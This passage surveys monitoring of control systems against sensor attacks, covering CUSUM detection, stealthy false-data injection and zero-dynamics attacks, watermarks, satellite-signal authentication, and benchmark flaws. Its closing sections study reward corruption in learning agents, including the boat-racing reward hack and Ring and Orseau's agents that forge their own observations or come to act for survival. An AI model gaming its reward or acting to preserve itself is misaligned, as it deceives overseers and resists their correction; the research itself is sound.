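Here z(k) is the size of the residual, and b is an allowance slightly larger than the average of z(k) in normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds a threshold. In normal operation, subtracting b keeps bringing S back to zero, but a persistent error makes S climb.

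For example, let the allowance be 1 and the threshold 4, and let the residuals be 0.4, 1.1, 0.6, 2.0, 2.4, 1.7 and 2.2. The total goes 0, 0.1, 0, 1.0, 2.4, 3.1 and 4.3, so the alarm comes at the seventh reading, the fourth in the run of high values. A test that flagged only single residuals above 3 would not have raised an alarm.

If the designer knows the distribution of readings before and after the change, z(k) − b can be replaced by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the new distribution explains the reading than the old one. Gary Lorden's theory of 1971, whose history *Beyond boundaries* (2024) tells, judges a monitor by its worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms. By that standard this version of CUSUM is exactly optimal, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes. When false alarms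 are very rare, its delay is approximately

delay = ln(mean samples between false alarms) / KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how much the distribution after the change differs from the one before. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to language models and explains it intuitively. Each reading after the change supplies, on average, evidence equal to the KL divergence, and the monitor must collect enough to justify an alarm at the permitted false alarm rate.

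For normally distributed noise, a shift of δ standard deviations in the mean has a KL divergence of δ²/2. If the designer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 samples, the detection delay is about ln(10,000), or 9.21, divided by that divergence. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 18 samples to detect (9.21/0.5), and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,840 (9.21/0.005). Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 5 samples to the delay for the larger shift, so the delay depends much more on the size of the shift than on the false alarm rate.

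The approximation overestimates the delay for the smaller shift because 1,840 samples is not short compared with the 10,000 between false alarms. A more exact calculation gives about 15 samples for the larger shift and 600 for the smaller one. Testing each reading separately at the same false alarm rate would take about 300 and 6,800 samples, respectively. With a reading every three minutes, CUSUM would detect the larger shift in about 45 minutes and the smaller one in about 30 hours.

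These figures assume that the shift in the residual persists, but it fades if the observer absorbs the error into its estimate. With the tank's gain of 0.2, a gauge error of one standard deviation of the innovation would raise the CUSUM total by slightly less than one standard deviation before the total began to fall. The threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 samples is more than seven standard deviations, so the monitor would probably never detect the error.

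### Sensor attacks on a simulated reactor

Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, tested CUSUM against false sensor readings in a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman plant. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kilopascals (kPa) and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. They monitored sensors for pressure, production rate and the share of one ingredient in the purged gas. A linear model predicted the readings from the control commands alone, so false readings could not distort its estimate as they would an observer's.

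To set the allowances, they simulated 10,000 runs of 40 hours without attacks. For the pressure sensor, they chose an allowance of 4.1 kPa and a very high threshold of 10,000. The high threshold was acceptable because the reactor took at least ten hours to become unsafe, and the monitor still detected attacks within a couple of hours. When the pressure sensor reported half the true value, the monitor raised an alarm at hour 10.7. Without a response, the reactor passed 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2. A further 1,000 runs without attacks produced no false alarms, which suggests, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one per 18 months of operation.

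The team also simulated attackers who knew the model, the allowance and the threshold. The monitor did not detect them, but the plant stayed safe. The reason is that the CUSUM rule limits an undetected error even if the attacker knows the rule. Over n readings, a constant error can be at most

threshold/n + allowance

At one reading every six minutes, an attack lasting 20 hours covers 200 readings, so the error can be no more than 10,000/200 + 4.1, or about 54 kPa, without raising an alarm. This is well below the 300 kPa between normal operation and danger. Over one hour the limit is about 1,000 kPa, but the reactor responds too slowly for such a brief error to do much harm. Errors that started small and grew were the most effective, but even these did not make the plant unsafe at the chosen thresholds.

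This plant suits the method unusually well because it is slow, its controllers tolerate disturbances, and it stays close enough to its normal state for a linear model to fit. Cárdenas and colleagues warn that many large control systems are less resilient.

### Measuring a monitor by the damage it permits

If an attacker adapts to stay below every alarm threshold, the detection rate is zero for every monitor and cannot show which one is better. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) instead compares monitors by plotting the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms.

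They tried this on a room-sized, six-stage water-treatment testbed in Singapore. One stage keeps the water near pH 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. A simple linear model with CUSUM caught every attack they launched, including one on the pump that a test of single readings missed. They then assumed an attacker who knew the monitor and kept the CUSUM statistic below the alarm threshold. With a linear model, even one of higher order, this attacker could push the water below pH 5 in less than three minutes, which damages the filters and pipes. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. A better model can gain time, but here it gained only a couple of minutes, and a person or an automatic system still had to respond.

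In another stage, the attacker made the gauge report a lower level than the true one so that a tank would overflow. When the monitor tested single readings, a large amount of water could spill undetected unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. CUSUM prevented the overflow at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes. If each reading is tested alone, an attacker can keep the error just below the threshold every time without raising an alarm. CUSUM keeps a running total, so once that total has reached the threshold, any further error larger than the allowance raises an alarm.

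The estimate of 170 minutes between false alarms is rough because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms. At that rate, a single tank would produce eight or nine false alarms a day. Urbina and colleagues call this tolerable, but a large plant may have thousands of signals.

They confirmed the advantage of CUSUM on network traffic from a large American water utility and in a simulation of power-grid frequency. Combining strongly correlated signals reduced the possible damage further if the attacker controlled only one of them. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues similarly use a later stage of a water-treatment process to reveal attacks on an earlier one. In the power-grid simulation, a controller that reacts to accumulated error brought the frequency back to normal after an attack on an actuator. False sensor readings caused lasting errors with or without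 such a controller, because the controller was correcting the false reading.

None of these bounds holds if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator, since the false readings can then match the model's predictions exactly.

### Inflated scores on recorded plant data

Most newer monitors are neural networks that researchers test on recordings rather than on a running plant. The best-known recording, SWaT, comes from the Singapore testbed. According to *SRLR* (2025), it covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, and attacks affect about 12% of the test samples. Researchers usually report the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacked samples that the monitor flags.

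Many papers apply point adjustment before scoring a monitor: if it flags any sample during an attack, every sample of that attack counts as detected. Attacks in SWaT are long, so even a monitor that flags one sample in a hundred at random will flag at least one in most attacks. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, found that random guessing scored 0.963 with point adjustment, higher than all seven published methods they tested. Without the adjustment, guessing scored 0.218, about the same as flagging every sample. Point adjustment also hides delay, because an alarm on the last sample of an attack counts as much as an alarm on the first.

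Without the adjustment, PCA scored 0.833 and the best published deep model scored 0.810. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a linear copy of TranAD, one of the deep models, which scored 0.800 compared with 0.799 for the original. They recommend that researchers stop using SWaT as a benchmark. Alves, Martins and colleagues reached a similar result on data from computer servers in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (2026). In 100 runs on each of 28 machines, PCA performed about as well as a widely used deep model, and outperformed it without point adjustment.

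Papers from 2026 still use SWaT, but their scores are not comparable even when they drop point adjustment. *CAAD* (2026) excludes results that rely on the adjustment and reports an F1 score of 0.952 for its own method, 0.261 for PCA and 0.323 for TranAD. Sarfraz and colleagues obtained far higher scores for PCA and TranAD. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 for its own method, almost exactly what PCA had achieved two years earlier. In *PhaseNet++* (2026), which also avoids the adjustment, attacks make up 21% of test windows (546 of 2,626), and a higher share of attacks makes a high F1 score easier to reach. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that rankings can change substantially with the metric, the tuning and the test procedure. The two evaluations of PCA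 differ by 0.6, which is more than most of the improvements such papers report, so SWaT scores are weak evidence that newer monitors are better.

A recording also can't show how attacks would adapt to a new monitor or how an alarm would affect what happens next, whatever the monitor's score.

### What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the controller can use the model's estimate in place of the suspect reading. Cárdenas and colleagues tested this response, and it kept the reactor safe in every attack the monitor detected. To measure the harm from false alarms, they cut the thresholds to a tenth and simulated 1,000 runs without attacks for each sensor. The monitor raised 61 false alarms for production rate, 106 for pressure and 53 for the purged gas. The highest pressure after any of them was 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in runs without a false alarm.

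The harm was small because the model was good and the plant was stable. Replacing a sound reading with the model's estimate removes the feedback that corrects the model's mistakes. A tank controlled this way could slowly empty through a leak that the model does not include. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimate only as a stopgap until a person investigates, which in their plant could take a couple of hours. Urbina and colleagues suggest judging automatic responses by the damage a false response does, rather than by the number of false alarms.

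A backup controller helps if the main controller has failed or an attacker has altered it. The Singapore testbed has a backup for each of its six main controllers. But a backup that receives the same corrupted reading will make the same mistake, so it needs a separate sensor or a model's estimate.

Shutdown is the usual last resort. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant has 11 automatic safety interlocks, six of which stop production. These interlocks use the plant's true state, so the false pressure reading cannot disable them, whereas real interlocks depend on sensors that can also fail. In the simulation, one interlock stops the heating and opens the vents at a true pressure of 4.0 bar, and another stops the plant at 4.35 bar.

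Stopping the plant is safe but expensive. With no operator to intervene, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a stop, at a total cost of $399,000 under the study's assumptions. Vyas and Mercangöz then let language models act as operators. The models could start standby pumps or change targets but could not override the interlocks. With checks on their proposed actions, three of the four models reduced the stops to between 5 and 8. The smallest model had 13 stops without checks, 7 when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 when a language model judged them. Only one of the ten kinds of fault was a corrupted sensor, so the results mostly concern failed equipment. The simulation also paused while a model was deciding, so the time it took to choose a response did not affect the results.

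## Proofs that some corruptions cannot be detected

An attacker can sometimes produce readings that match a monitor's predictions without controlling every sensor. Control theorists have proved when such readings exist and how much harm they can hide. Some of the proofs concern one common detection test, and others apply to every test that uses the same observations.

### False readings that fit the model of a power grid

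The control centre of an electricity grid collects readings of power flows and uses them to estimate the grid's state, mainly the voltage angles at its junctions, which engineers call buses. In a common simplified model,

y = Hx + e

Here y is the list of readings, x is the state and e is the meters' error. The matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The centre finds the estimate x̂ by least squares and raises an alarm if the residual, y − Hx̂, is too large, as RAIM does.

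Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test has a blind spot. If an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any c, the estimate moves by exactly c and the residual stays the same:

(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

A small example is a grid of three buses joined by three identical lines. One bus is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the other two have angles x₁ and x₂. The flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its ends, so in suitable units the meters on the three lines measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If they read 5.1, 2.0 and 2.8, the estimate of (x₁, x₂) is (5.0, 2.1). The residuals are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, and their squares sum to 0.03. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 1% threshold for that sum is 0.066, so there is no alarm.

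Raising only the first reading by 2 increases the sum to 1.76 and sets off the alarm. Raising both the first and the third by 2 changes the estimate to (7.0, 2.1) but leaves all three residuals unchanged. Uncorrupted meters would have given these same readings if x₁ had been 2 higher, so a test of this one set of readings cannot detect the corruption. The three sensors that all read 4 units too high are the simplest case of the same theorem, where H is a single column of ones.

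The attacker has to alter only the meters whose entries in Hc are not zero. There may be few of these, because each meter depends on a few nearby buses. In simulations of a standard 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that altering 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable.

Protecting some of the meters can rule out the attack. If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, any non-zero c would have to change at least one of them. But this takes at least as many protected meters as there are state variables, about 300 in this grid.

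The theorem does not show that the attack is easy. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that maintenance and equipment failures often change a grid's layout, and that normally only the control centres have the current one. Many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice something wrong.

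### Why single snapshots are not enough

The grid test uses one set of readings at a time. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved that this kind of test misses every attack that acts on the plant but not on its sensors. Suppose a tank has two gauges and someone secretly drains water from it. Both gauges correctly show the lower level, so comparing them does not reveal the theft. A monitor with a record of how much water the pumps delivered can detect that the level is too low.

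Using the plant's behaviour over time also makes false readings harder to construct, because each must fit the ones before it. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, compared snapshot and dynamic tests on a standard 14-bus grid. Altering four measurements can be enough to evade a snapshot test. A dynamic test detects any set of false measurements, however many the attacker alters, provided that one angle measurement is exact and the attacker cannot alter it. This result assumes a noise-free grid and an attacker who changes only measurements.

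Dynamic tests also miss some attacks. An attack is undetectable if the readings are identical to those of an unattacked plant that started in another state. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, for linear systems, this happens exactly when the attack excites only the system's zero dynamics. These are internal motions that an input can drive while every sensor output stays at zero.

A system with two quantities is enough to show how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ be deviations from normal, and suppose that only x₁ has a sensor. An attacker adds a to the command that the actuator receives:

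x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + x₂(k) + a(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.9x₂(k) − 0.3a(k)

Without an attack, both deviations shrink toward zero. While x₂ is positive, it pushes x₁ up, and the sensor would show this. The attacker cancels the push by setting a equal to −x₂. The sensor then stays at zero, but the cancellations also make x₂ grow by 20% a step instead of shrinking by 10%. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it reaches about 91 after 50 steps. The sensor works correctly throughout, and the corruption is in the command, but the same theorem also covers attacks on readings.

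If the second equation had +0.3a instead of −0.3a, the attack would make x₂ shrink by 40% a step and do almost no harm. Teixeira and colleagues explain that, in general, zero dynamics that decay are mostly harmless, while those that grow can drive a plant out of its safe range. They also note that the attack is perfectly invisible only if the plant starts in the matching internal state. Otherwise the sensor shows a disturbance at first, though noise may hide a small one.

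### A limit on every possible test

In a noisy system, an attack can leave a trace that is too faint to use. The KL divergence between the attacked and the normal history of observations measures how faint it is. If this divergence is D, then every monitor obeys

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

*Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) uses this bound to define an attack that no monitor can reliably detect. If D is zero, the monitor can only guess. If D is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.10, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% detects at most 11% of such attacks.

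The bound holds for neural networks and for tests unknown to the attacker, because no calculation can add evidence that the observations do not contain. The illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues exploit the same limit in learning agents.

### How much harm a faint attack can do

Evidence of an attack usually accumulates over time, so Bai and colleagues measure an attack by ε, its divergence per step. If a monitor may miss only a fixed share of attacks, its false alarm rate can fall no faster than roughly e^(−εk) over k steps. At an ε of 0.01, it takes about 920 steps to bring the rate down to 1 in 10,000.

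They then calculated how much an attacker who replaces the commands can worsen the controller's predictions. With one sensor, the mean squared error of the predicted reading can rise by at most δ − 1 times the normal variance of the innovation, where δ is the largest solution of

δ = 1 + 2ε + ln δ

The error can rise by 21% of that variance when ε is 0.01 and by 2% when ε is 0.0001, so an attack that is a hundred times harder to detect can still do about a tenth of the harm. When ε is zero, an attack can do no harm. Observing the plant's state does not help the attacker exceed the limit, and the only live information the attacker needs for the most harmful attack is the normal command.

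This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on the sensors being uncorrupted and on Bai and colleagues' assumption that the system has no zero dynamics of the kind in the two-quantity example.

Khazraei and Pajic proved a result for sensor attacks that is much worse for the defender. If a plant is unstable by itself but stable under its controller, an attacker who controls all the sensors can drive it arbitrarily far from where it should be, with an arbitrarily small chance of detection. Many systems fit this description, such as a drone that would tip over without constant correction.

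For example, suppose that the plant's deviation from its target grows by 10% a step unless the controller corrects it:

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The attacker subtracts s(k) from the reading, where s starts at 0.01 and also grows by 10% a step. Apart from sensor noise, the false reading is x − s, and it obeys the plant's own equation:

x(k+1) − s(k+1) = 1.1[x(k) − s(k)] + u(k) + w(k)

The readings therefore look like those of a healthy plant that started 0.01 lower. The controller keeps the false value near the target, so the true value drifts away with s, which reaches 138 after 100 steps. If the plant's noise and the sensor's noise both have a standard deviation of 1, D never exceeds about 0.00002, however long the attack lasts, so no test's detection rate could exceed its false alarm rate by more than half a percentage point. A smaller starting error would make the attack even harder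 to detect, and would delay the harm but not prevent it.

Good control can make this problem worse. The only trace of the attack is the small discrepancy at the start, which disappears sooner when the controlled plant recovers faster from disturbances. Faster recovery therefore lowers Khazraei and Pajic's upper bound on the divergence.

The theorem also applies to some controllers that use learned perception, such as a neural network that steers by camera images. It allows nonlinear plants and almost any controller, as long as small changes in the readings cause proportionately small changes in the controller's internal state. But it assumes each reading is a smooth function of the plant's state plus normally distributed noise. Camera images can change abruptly when one object hides another, and their errors are rarely normal. The attacker would also have to supply the images the camera would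 have recorded from the false position. The theorem therefore shows that complexity alone does not make a learned controller safe, but it cannot reliably quantify how detectable an attack on a real camera would be.

### When the choice of sensor decides the outcome

An attacker who controls only some of the sensors may still succeed, depending on which ones. Sui, Mo and colleagues found conditions that determine whether such an attack can succeed against a linear system with noise, in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020). They call a system vulnerable if an attack can make the estimation error grow without limit while the change in the residual stays below a fixed bound.

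One example amounts to a cart with a speed sensor and a position sensor. An attacker who controls only the position sensor can increase the error in the reported position a little at a time without being detected, because the cart moves the same way wherever it is, so its motion does not reveal a constant position error. If the attacker controls only the speed sensor, the error stays bounded, because successive uncorrupted position readings reveal the true speed.

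In the first case, a slower attack is harder to detect. Suppose the position error grows by d each step until it reaches X. This takes X/d steps, and each contributes evidence roughly proportional to d², so the total is proportional to Xd. Halving d therefore halves the total evidence, and even CUSUM cannot make up for this.

Sui and colleagues calculated a limit on the error for systems that are not vulnerable. The limit is proportional to the permitted change in the residual. Designers can use this to decide which sensors to protect. In the cart, securing the position sensor matters far more than securing the speed sensor.

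### Keeping enough sensors out of the attacker's reach

If nobody knows which sensors are corrupt, the controller needs a larger majority of uncorrupted ones. In *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi showed that the true state can be recovered despite up to q corrupt sensors exactly when any two different starting states produce different histories of readings on more than 2q sensors.

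The agent with two sensors reading 10 and 14 could not tell which to believe. Similarly, if only two sensors can distinguish state A from state B and one of them may be corrupt, the agent cannot tell which state is real when they disagree. A third such sensor would settle it. If up to q sensors may be corrupt, having more than q that can distinguish the two states is enough to detect that something is wrong, but not necessarily to recover the state.

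The condition applies to whole histories of readings, so a sensor counts even if its readings take several steps to differ between A and B. For example, measuring a cart's speed with a position sensor takes two readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues extended the result to attacks on the plant itself. A monitor can identify any k corrupt channels only if every attack on up to 2k channels is detectable.

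Checking this for a real plant can take a lot of computation because there are so many combinations of channels. With 50 state variables and measurements in total and 5 possible corruptions, a direct check needs about 10 billion tests. Pasqualetti and colleagues also give quicker checks based on how the parts of a system are connected. Noise makes exact recovery impossible, so the controller can only limit its error.

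The more serious weakness is that q is an assumption. An attacker who takes over a network device shared by ten sensors controls all ten, however small q is assumed to be.

### Secret signals and replayed readings

In a replay attack, an attacker records a plant's readings during normal operation and plays them back while disturbing the plant. Teixeira and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to know the plant's model. In steady operation, old readings have the same statistics as new ones, and many observers soon converge to the recorded data, so the residual looks normal. The attack may fail if some sensors still send live readings, since these may not match the recording.

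Mo and Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). The controller adds a small random signal, now usually called a watermark, to its commands. Recorded readings differ from live ones because they contain the response to an old watermark instead of the current one.

During a replay, the readings lack the expected response to the watermark and contain an unrelated one instead. If the watermark moves the next reading by a random amount with half the standard deviation of the normal residual, and we ignore its later effects, the divergence is about 0.14 per step. With one false alarm in 10,000 steps, CUSUM would then need about 67 steps to detect the replay. Doubling the size of the watermark would cut this to about 14 steps.

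The watermark disturbs the plant even when there is no attack, so the operator accepts worse control all the time to protect against an event that may never happen. In Mo and Sinopoli's setting, the loss in control performance is proportional to the watermark's variance, so doubling the watermark's amplitude makes the loss four times as large.

A watermark also fails against an attacker who knows the plant's model and can add to the live readings instead of replacing them. In a linear system, the reading is the sum of the response to the watermark and the response to the attack. The attacker can use the model to calculate the response to the attack and subtract it from the reading, which leaves the response to the watermark unchanged. This doesn't require knowing the watermark. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that if an attack on a linear system is undetectable, it remains undetectable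 whatever signal a monitor adds. Watermarks are therefore useful against replay, but not against this stronger attack.

### Authentic messages and delayed signals

Cryptography can show that a message came from the right sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), in operation since July 2025, does this for satellite navigation. Each satellite broadcasts a short code computed from its navigation data with a secret key, then releases the key about half a minute later so that receivers can check the code. A forger who learns the key only then is too late to use it.

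Genuine signals that arrive late pass this check. If someone picks up the satellites' signals and rebroadcasts them, the data and the codes are still valid. OSNMA requires the receiver's clock to be correct only to within tens of seconds, but a delay of 33 nanoseconds adds 10 metres to a measured distance. If every signal has the same extra delay, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and calculates the position of the antenna that picked up the signals. Unequal delays can produce other false positions.

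Authenticating the ranging signal as well, which Galileo was still testing in September 2026, makes signals harder to forge. But a relayed copy also contains the authentic ranging code, so the receiver needs other evidence of when the signal should have arrived. A relay can only delay signals, so an independent clock accurate to a microsecond would reveal any longer delay common to all of them.

According to Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact*, authentication of the correction messages from satellite-based augmentation systems is several years away. An attacker needs only one false signal to forge these messages. The forgery can shift an aircraft's calculated position without changing its measured velocity or acceleration, so comparing those measurements with other sensors does not reveal the forgery. In a simulation, forged corrections could cause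 position errors of up to 32 kilometres in the older L1 service and 6 kilometres in the newer L5 service.

The article proposes limiting the harm in the meantime. GPS satellites very rarely have large errors, and two almost never have them at once. A receiver can therefore reject the correction service if two or more GPS satellites have implausibly large corrections, and ignore any single GPS satellite with a correction above 30 metres. This would reduce the largest errors to between 300 and 1,500 metres for L1 and between 150 and 750 metres for L5. It leaves out forged corrections for the ionosphere on L1 and for Galileo satellites on L5. The remaining errors are far above the 40-metre limit for an approach.

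Authentication also can't show that a sensor measured the right thing. If someone cools a thermometer with ice, it sends a correctly signed false temperature. Pasqualetti and colleagues make a similar point about insiders with valid credentials and about attacks on the plant itself.

### What the attacker must know and control

Each result depends on what the attacker knows and can alter.

| Result | Knowledge needed | Access needed |
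|---|---|---|
| False readings leave a grid's residual unchanged (Liu and colleagues) | The current H | Every meter for which Hc is not zero |
| A zero-dynamics attack on commands stays hidden (Teixeira and colleagues) | An exact model of the plant, but no live data | The actuators' commands |
| Harm is limited at a given ε (Bai and colleagues) | The plant's model, its noise levels and the normal commands | Commands only |
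| An unstable plant drifts without limit (Khazraei and Pajic) | The plant's model, state and commands; for linear plants, only the matrices A and C | All sensors |
| A watermark fails (Pasqualetti and colleagues) | The plant's model, but not the watermark | Channels where false signals add to real ones |
| A replay goes unnoticed (Teixeira and colleagues) | Recorded readings, but no model | The sensors that the attacker recorded, usually all of them |

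Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the plant's exact state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Their proofs that attacks can be detected in a noise-free system therefore hold for weaker attackers too. Their proofs that some attacks are undetectable are harder to apply, because a real attacker may not be able to carry out those attacks. An attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and noise also hides some attacks that would otherwise be detectable.

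An attacker can sometimes avoid detection with only partial knowledge of the plant. Teixeira and colleagues describe a zero-dynamics attack that needs a model of only one part of a plant, provided that the disturbance does not spread to the rest. Errors in the attacker's model do leave a trace, but it may appear late. In the unstable plant example, suppose the attacker believes that deviations grow by 9% a step, but they actually grow by 10%. The false readings then depart from the plant's equation by 0.01s each step. When s reaches 100, after about 107 steps, the plant is already 100 units from its target and the residual has shifted by about one standard deviation. CUSUM detects a shift of that size in about 15 steps.

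## Theory of agents whose reports of success are corrupted

Engineers can check a pressure gauge against a model that predicts its reading. A learning agent seldom has such a model for its reward, because it learns what its task is from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows when an agent can still learn its task from rewards that may be wrong.

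### True reward and observed reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states, receives a reward in each, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Everitt and colleagues give every state s a true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, which expresses what the designer wants. The agent does not see it. It observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

where Cₛ is the corruption function for that state. In a healthy state, Cₛ changes nothing. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so that it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is.

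In another example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The game reported the score correctly, but Everitt and colleagues still count this as corruption because the score departed from what the designers wanted. Their definition therefore covers more than faulty or forged signals.

One measure of an agent's failure is its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

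### Opposite worlds that look the same

Suppose a robot can stay in the kitchen or in the shower, and observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. These rewards may be correct, or both may be inverted, so that the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The robot would observe the same things in both cases, so the KL divergence between the two observation distributions is zero and no monitor of those observations can tell the cases apart.

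A robot that spends 80% of its time in the shower averages 0.8 if the rewards are correct and 0.2 if they are inverted. The two averages add up to 1 however it divides its time, so in one of the two cases it gets at most 0.5, when it could have had 1.

Everitt and colleagues generalise this by pairing every possible world with a mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function hides the change. In a no-free-lunch theorem, they prove that if the corruption function can be any function, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. They admit that this is unsurprising, since without any limit on corruption the observed reward gives no information about the true one. A designer therefore has to assume something about how rewards can be corrupted, just as a satellite receiver needs a fault model.

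### Suspicion without a way to check

Everitt and colleagues make the natural assumption that at most q states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state, stay in any of them, and choose from many good ones. They then consider an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and uses Bayesian reasoning to maximise the true reward it expects.

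This agent can do as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward. With ten risky states, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. Suppose that after visiting every state, it settles on the one that shows a reward of 1. It would have seen the same rewards if that state's true reward were 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 had a true reward of 1. This requires only two corrupt states. Revisiting the states does not help, because each one gives the same reading every time.

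### Feedback from somewhere else

The agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot's only information about the shower comes from the faulty sensor there. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

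Suppose that at most one of the two rooms corrupts what the robot hears. In both rooms, it hears that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. If either value were false, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the robot can conclude that both values are true. Without decoupled feedback, it would observe each room's reward only while in that room. It could then rule out only the case in which both values are wrong, so the kitchen and shower might be worth 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

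Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, correct reports always outnumber false ones. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi needed the same majority for sensors.

The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about. This is reasonable for a sensor that fails in the shower, but not for a person who is wrong about showers and would give the same wrong answer in every room. Asking that person in more rooms would only repeat the error.

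Some training methods come closer to meeting the condition than others. A person can evaluate a robot's behaviour after the robot returns to a laboratory where its sensors are known to work. An agent can also learn about almost any situation, from almost anywhere, through stories about how people behave. Inferring the reward from a person's actions is less reliable, because an action mostly shows how that person values states within easy reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent misperceives a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person likes that state, and stays there permanently.

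Even where the theorem holds, it does not guarantee that the agent will detect corruption before its first mistake. The agent learns by visiting states, including corrupt ones, and the proof assumes that it can always leave them. The proof also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if that information is corrupt too.

### What the simulations tested

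The paper's simulations tested quantilisation, not decoupled feedback. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward. The world was a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each.

With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01 after a million steps. The best quantilising agent averaged the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With a single goal tile, the best threshold gave a true reward of 0.38 and the strictest gave 0.05. Results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks a tile at random and stays on it.

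Quantilisation can work without detecting corruption. If good states far outnumber corrupt ones, a random choice is unlikely to land on a corrupt one. In the easy environments described above, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses no more than about 6% of the possible reward.

An agent can detect corruption if it follows a recognisable pattern. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) showed this for "spiky" corruption, where, roughly, corrupt rewards stand out sharply from those of nearby states. The paper's algorithm found the corrupt states in two simple grid worlds and learned the best behaviour despite them. But a genuine reward that occurs in only one place would also stand out, so the method suits tasks in which true rewards change gradually.

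### Agents that would rather be deceived

An agent may also know an observation is false and prefer it to the truth. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. The agent can program the box to replace anything the environment sends with anything the agent chooses. They ask what four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would do once the agents had good reason to think they had such a box.

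| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum for good | The reward is part of what it observes |
| A goal | Forges the observations that count as reaching the goal | Forging is quicker than doing the work |
| Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | The real environment would cause errors |
| Knowledge | Mostly leaves the box alone | Its own forgeries teach it nothing |

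The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists before trying to use it. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above two-thirds. It can forge only its reward and leave its other observations accurate. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also alter the agent's code, such an agent may come to behave like one whose only aim is to survive, because its forged reward then depends only on its survival.

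They present these results as arguments, with full proofs only where they could. The argument about knowledge strictly applies only to an agent that already knows how its environment works, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. A knowledge-seeking agent is also of limited use to someone who wants a particular job done.

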